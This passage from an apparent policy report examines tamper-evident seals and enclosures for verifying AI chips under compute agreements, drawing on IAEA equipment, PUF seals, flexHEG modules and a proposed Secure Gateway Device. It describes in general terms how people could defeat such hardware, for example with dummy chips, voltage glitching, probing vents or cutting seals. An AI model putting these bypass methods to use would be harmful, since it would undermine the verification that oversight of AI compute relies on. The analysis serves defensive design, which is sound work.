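The team also placed two sensors on opposite sides of a 30 cm sheet of the fabric and cut the sheet down the middle. A second before the cut was complete, the resistance had risen only about 2.5%, from 5.29 to 5.42 ohms. When the halves separated, the reading jumped to 30 ohms, the highest value the system could display. The fabric can therefore detect a complete cut, but a drill hole would presumably change the resistance by much less than 2.5%. The published test did not include a drill hole.

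Temperature also affects the readings. If the fabric behaves like copper, whose resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree, warming it by 6 °C would change the readings as much as the long cut. Each sensor has a precise reference resistor, which corrects for drift in the electronics. The software could also tell warming of the whole sheet from damage in one place, but a server's hot exhaust would heat the fabric unevenly. The seal therefore seems better suited to a crate in a storeroom than to a running machine.

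### The sealed core of an IAEA camera

The cameras in the IAEA's Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS) already use a powered, sealed module to protect cryptographic keys. A secure core contains the critical electronics and the optical sensor. The core encrypts and authenticates each picture before sending it out, so an intruder who reaches the cables or storage outside can delete pictures but cannot convincingly alter them. If someone breaks into the housing, the camera destroys its keys.

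Smartt and Gastelum list anodized aluminium and optical fibres in the walls among the camera module's protections. The IAEA describes three layers of cryptographic protection for the data and several layers of tamper indication, some passive and some active. Batteries can run the camera for long periods, so an operator cannot disable the protection just by switching off the power.

The optical sensor has to be inside the core. If it were outside, an intruder could feed false pictures into the cable between the sensor and the processor, and the processor would authenticate them. For the same reason, the enclosure of any instrument that monitors AI chips has to include the point where the instrument takes its measurements.

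Such equipment also takes a long time to develop. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014) reports that the IAEA, other inspectorates and suppliers worked on the camera for more than five years before it was ready for field use. The procurement included independent assessments. An enclosure for AI chips would be harder to design, because the chips produce far more heat than a camera and belong to the inspected party.

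### Identifying the object itself

Someone could move a label to another object, so inspectors prefer to identify an important object by its own features. The IAEA, for example, identifies cylinders of uranium gas by scanning them with a laser. It also maps container welds with a laser, which can help confirm that a container is the one inspectors examined before.

An inspectorate could try the same method on server cases. It would first have to test whether mass-produced cases differ enough from one another, and whether scratches from normal handling would spoil the match. The laser would identify only the case, which could contain a different circuit board, just as a genuine cylinder could contain less uranium than declared.

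A physical unclonable function (PUF) can identify the chip inside. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and a PUF measures some of the tiny differences to generate a secret number. A common type uses memory cells, each of which tends to settle at the same value, 0 or 1, whenever the power comes on. The chip can use the number as a key to prove its identity, and the key disappears when the power goes off.

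An ordinary PUF of this kind identifies the chip but does not detect tampering elsewhere in the module. To detect that tampering, designers can build the PUF into the enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests embedding a conductive mesh in the wall and deriving the key from the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling through the mesh changes these properties, so the module can no longer produce the correct key. This works without a battery, and inspectors can discover the damage when the power returns. The design resembles Johnston's "anti-evidence" seals, which erase a secret when someone opens them.

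Generating the key from such a PUF may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so Petrie and Aarne recommend adding sensors that respond within milliseconds. An attacker with laboratory equipment might also read the key from the circuits while the module is using it. The attacker could then imitate the module without reproducing the mesh, just as someone with an EOSS seal's keys could imitate the seal.

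Sandia has built prototypes of a PUF seal called the SecuritySeal. They are about the size of a credit card, according to Machine Design's *High-Tech Seal Provides Another Level of Security*. A film containing a complex circuit covers the seal. If someone lifts or slides the film, the circuit's resistance changes and the seal gives the wrong response to a reading device. The seal could secure the joint of a case, but it does not protect the walls. The article gives no figures for false alarms or undetected attacks.

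### A crate of chips

Suppose an owner puts 64 AI chips into a crate and agrees not to use them. The packing list has 64 serial numbers, but four of the packages contain dummies, and the four real chips are running somewhere else. If an inspector seals the crate without looking inside, the seal will stay intact even though four chips are missing. When someone opens the crate a year later, the owner can blame the factory or the carrier.

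The inspector therefore has to verify the contents just before she closes the crate. Counting packages and reading labels is not enough, because anyone can move a label to a dummy. She could connect each chip to a power supply and check that it responds with the expected key. She might as well test all 64, because a random sample would have to include 33 of them to have a 95% chance of containing at least one of the four dummies.

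She also has to watch the chips from the test until the crate closes. She can then fit an FVPS, or a COBRA if the loop passes behind fittings she cannot see. The crate produces no heat and needs no cables or cooling.

Handling is a bigger concern. A forklift can tear off an exposed seal, and vibration on a long journey can wear a loop against a sharp edge. Crates should have recessed fittings. The inspectorate should also test the whole crate in transport, since a fall can break the fitting even if the seal survives. After an accidental break, an inspector can open the crate and test the chips again.

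Shrink-wrap could protect the rest of the crate. Smartt and Gastelum describe a tamper-indicating version made of several continuous layers of film with different ink patterns. Heat shrinks the film around the object, and the inspector photographs the result. To hide a hole, an intruder would have to reproduce the way the patterns overlap. The film could tear in transit, so it is better suited to crates in storage.

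Passive seals reveal an opening only when someone inspects them, and this delay matters more for chips than for nuclear material. Stolen nuclear material takes time to turn into a weapon, whereas a thief can use working chips as soon as he connects them. If inspectors visit every three months, he could use the chips for almost three months before they notice. The inspectorate might accept this delay for a small crate. Active loop seals that report openings remotely would be better for a warehouse with tens of thousands of chips, with passive seals as a second layer. During transport, an active seal can log openings for inspectors to read on arrival.

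### A module that stays closed while it runs

In the flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) proposals, an AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which monitors how the chip is used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enclosing the chip's memory as well. The guarantee processor would encrypt and authenticate data leaving the enclosure. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the processor would wipe its keys, and it could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

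According to Petrie and Aarne, tamper evidence is enough if inspectors only need to verify past computing, because they can discover the tampering later. If the owner has instead promised not to run certain programs in the future, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an intruder can bypass the controls. An agreement that relies on inspections can therefore use the simpler, tamper-evident enclosure.

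Heat is the main obstacle to using a nuclear enclosure for AI chips. One chip can produce up to 1,200 watts of heat, so eight can produce up to 9.6 kilowatts. A closed box would overheat, but any vent could let an intruder in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metallised foam, which blocks any straight path for a tool, and using radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape. However, the radio-sensing prototype they cite was tested only with metal probes, and an intruder might use glass or plastic.

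Liquid cooling is easier to combine with a sealed enclosure. The coolant can circulate in a closed loop inside and pass its heat through a metal surface to a second loop outside, so no pipe connects the interior to the building. Another option is a thin protective layer between the chip and its cooler, but the layer would have to conduct heat extremely well.

Network and power cables also have to enter the enclosure. Encryption protects the data in a network cable outside the enclosure, but an attacker can also use the power supply. In voltage glitching, an attacker briefly changes the supply voltage while a chip checks a digital signature, which can make the chip accept software it should reject. This attack can leave the enclosure undamaged, so the enclosure also needs voltage sensors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that attackers may also find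 weaknesses at the interfaces, where they could take the parts apart and reassemble them without damage. Constant vibration from fans or pumps could loosen these joints, and designers would have to make sure it does not cause false alarms.

### Repairs, size and false alarms

A larger enclosure is quicker to develop because it needs less adaptation to a particular chip, but it is more likely to contain something that breaks. If one chip in 18 fails each year, as in the 1,000-rack example, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 37% for an enclosure with eight chips and about 98% for one with 72.

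The operator could avoid repairs by including spare chips. To still have 72 working after three years, it would need to start with about 86 on average, or 19% more. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that developers would tolerate an added cost of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. Spares would use up almost all of that 20% unless the chips are more reliable than this example assumes.

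The alternative is to treat a module with one or a few chips as a replaceable part. Technicians would remove the whole module without opening it, and inspectors would examine it before anyone repaired it. This would need a stock of checked replacements, like the one in the rack repair described earlier.

False alarms would cost more if the enclosure destroyed its contents. If 0.1% of the 72,000 chips at the example site were disabled by mistake each year, the operator would lose 72 chips, worth about $4 million in total. If the enclosure only recorded tampering, the same errors would lead to inspections instead. This is another reason to use tamper evidence alone where an agreement allows it.

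### How far the designs have come

Full-surface sensing would suit powered modules best, but the existing equipment was mostly designed for other purposes.

| Status | Equipment | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In use at the IAEA | NGSS camera core, powder-painted cabinets, FVPS and COBRA | Field experience, but few details of attempts to defeat them |
| Commercial, for other uses | Secure processors from IBM and Private Machines | Highest rating under a US government standard |
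| Laboratory prototypes | Whole Container Seal, SecuritySeal | One published cut test for the fabric; no figures for the SecuritySeal |
| Under commercial development | TamperSec enclosures for AI hardware | The company's own claims |
| Proposals | flexHEG enclosures, Secure Gateway Device | Designs and estimates |

The commercial processors in the table protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne write that nobody has publicly broken the current models, although someone broke an older IBM model. The manufacturers reveal little about how the processors work. Petrie and Aarne expect that states could probably defeat even the best enclosures available, but they cannot estimate the cost per device.

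TamperSec is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a job advertisement for the company, jonathan h claims that its product prevents modifications to AI chips even at the scale of nanometres. The advertisement was for engineers to design and build prototypes, and it gives no test results. There appear to be no published measurements of how well any enclosure for AI accelerators withstands attack, or how often it raises a false alarm in a working data center.

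Weak enclosures may still be useful if a cheater has to defeat many of them. If someone tampers with 100 of 1,000 modules, inspectors who examine 29 at random have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100, though they still need to recognise the damage. Petrie and Aarne make a similar argument for using ordinary nuclear seals on large numbers of chips.

### A box for the inspectors' instruments

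This argument is much weaker for a monitoring box, because a single box may cover thousands of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Secure Gateway Device that would sit between a data center and the outside world. It would remove hidden signals from the format and timing of the traffic, then send inspectors a fingerprint of the contents, as the network taps described earlier do.

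Each side has a reason to open the box. The operator might want to stop it from recording some of the traffic, and the inspectorate might want to copy the traffic, which usually passes through the device unencrypted. Cankaya and colleagues therefore avoid any processor that both sides have to trust. Passive splitters divide the light in an optical fibre, so the operator can see everything the device sends to the inspectors. The two sides also generate random numbers jointly, so neither can use them to hide a message.

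Cankaya and colleagues assume that others will monitor the building so that nobody can route a cable around the box. They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, and consider physical security one of the main challenges at full scale.

The NGSS camera core is the best model for the monitoring box. Fibres or a fine conductive mesh in the walls could protect the whole surface, while an active loop seal on the door would report when it is opened. The box should also enclose the splitters and the ends of the monitored cables, for the same reason that the camera's core contains its optical sensor. If the electronics produce little enough heat, the metal walls can carry it away without vents. Otherwise, the box needs a protected heat exchanger or air path.

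Inspectors and the operator could each attach their own seals to the monitoring box. Inspectors would then know if the operator had opened it, and the operator would know if inspectors had changed its contents. But neither side could repair the box alone. Replacing the whole box would be quicker than repairing it on site, but inspectors could not take the old one straight to their laboratory, because Cankaya's wider system does not allow confidential data to leave the facility, even encrypted. The two sides would have to examine the box there, or agree on how to erase its memory without destroying any evidence of tampering.

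A false alarm on this box could cast doubt on the records of an entire cluster. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that inspectors can't tell from a technical mismatch alone whether someone cheated or a component failed. If they excuse every mismatch as a fault, a cheater runs little risk, but if they treat every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. A second device on the same cables, in its own enclosure and with a different type of seal, could preserve a record when the first device fails.
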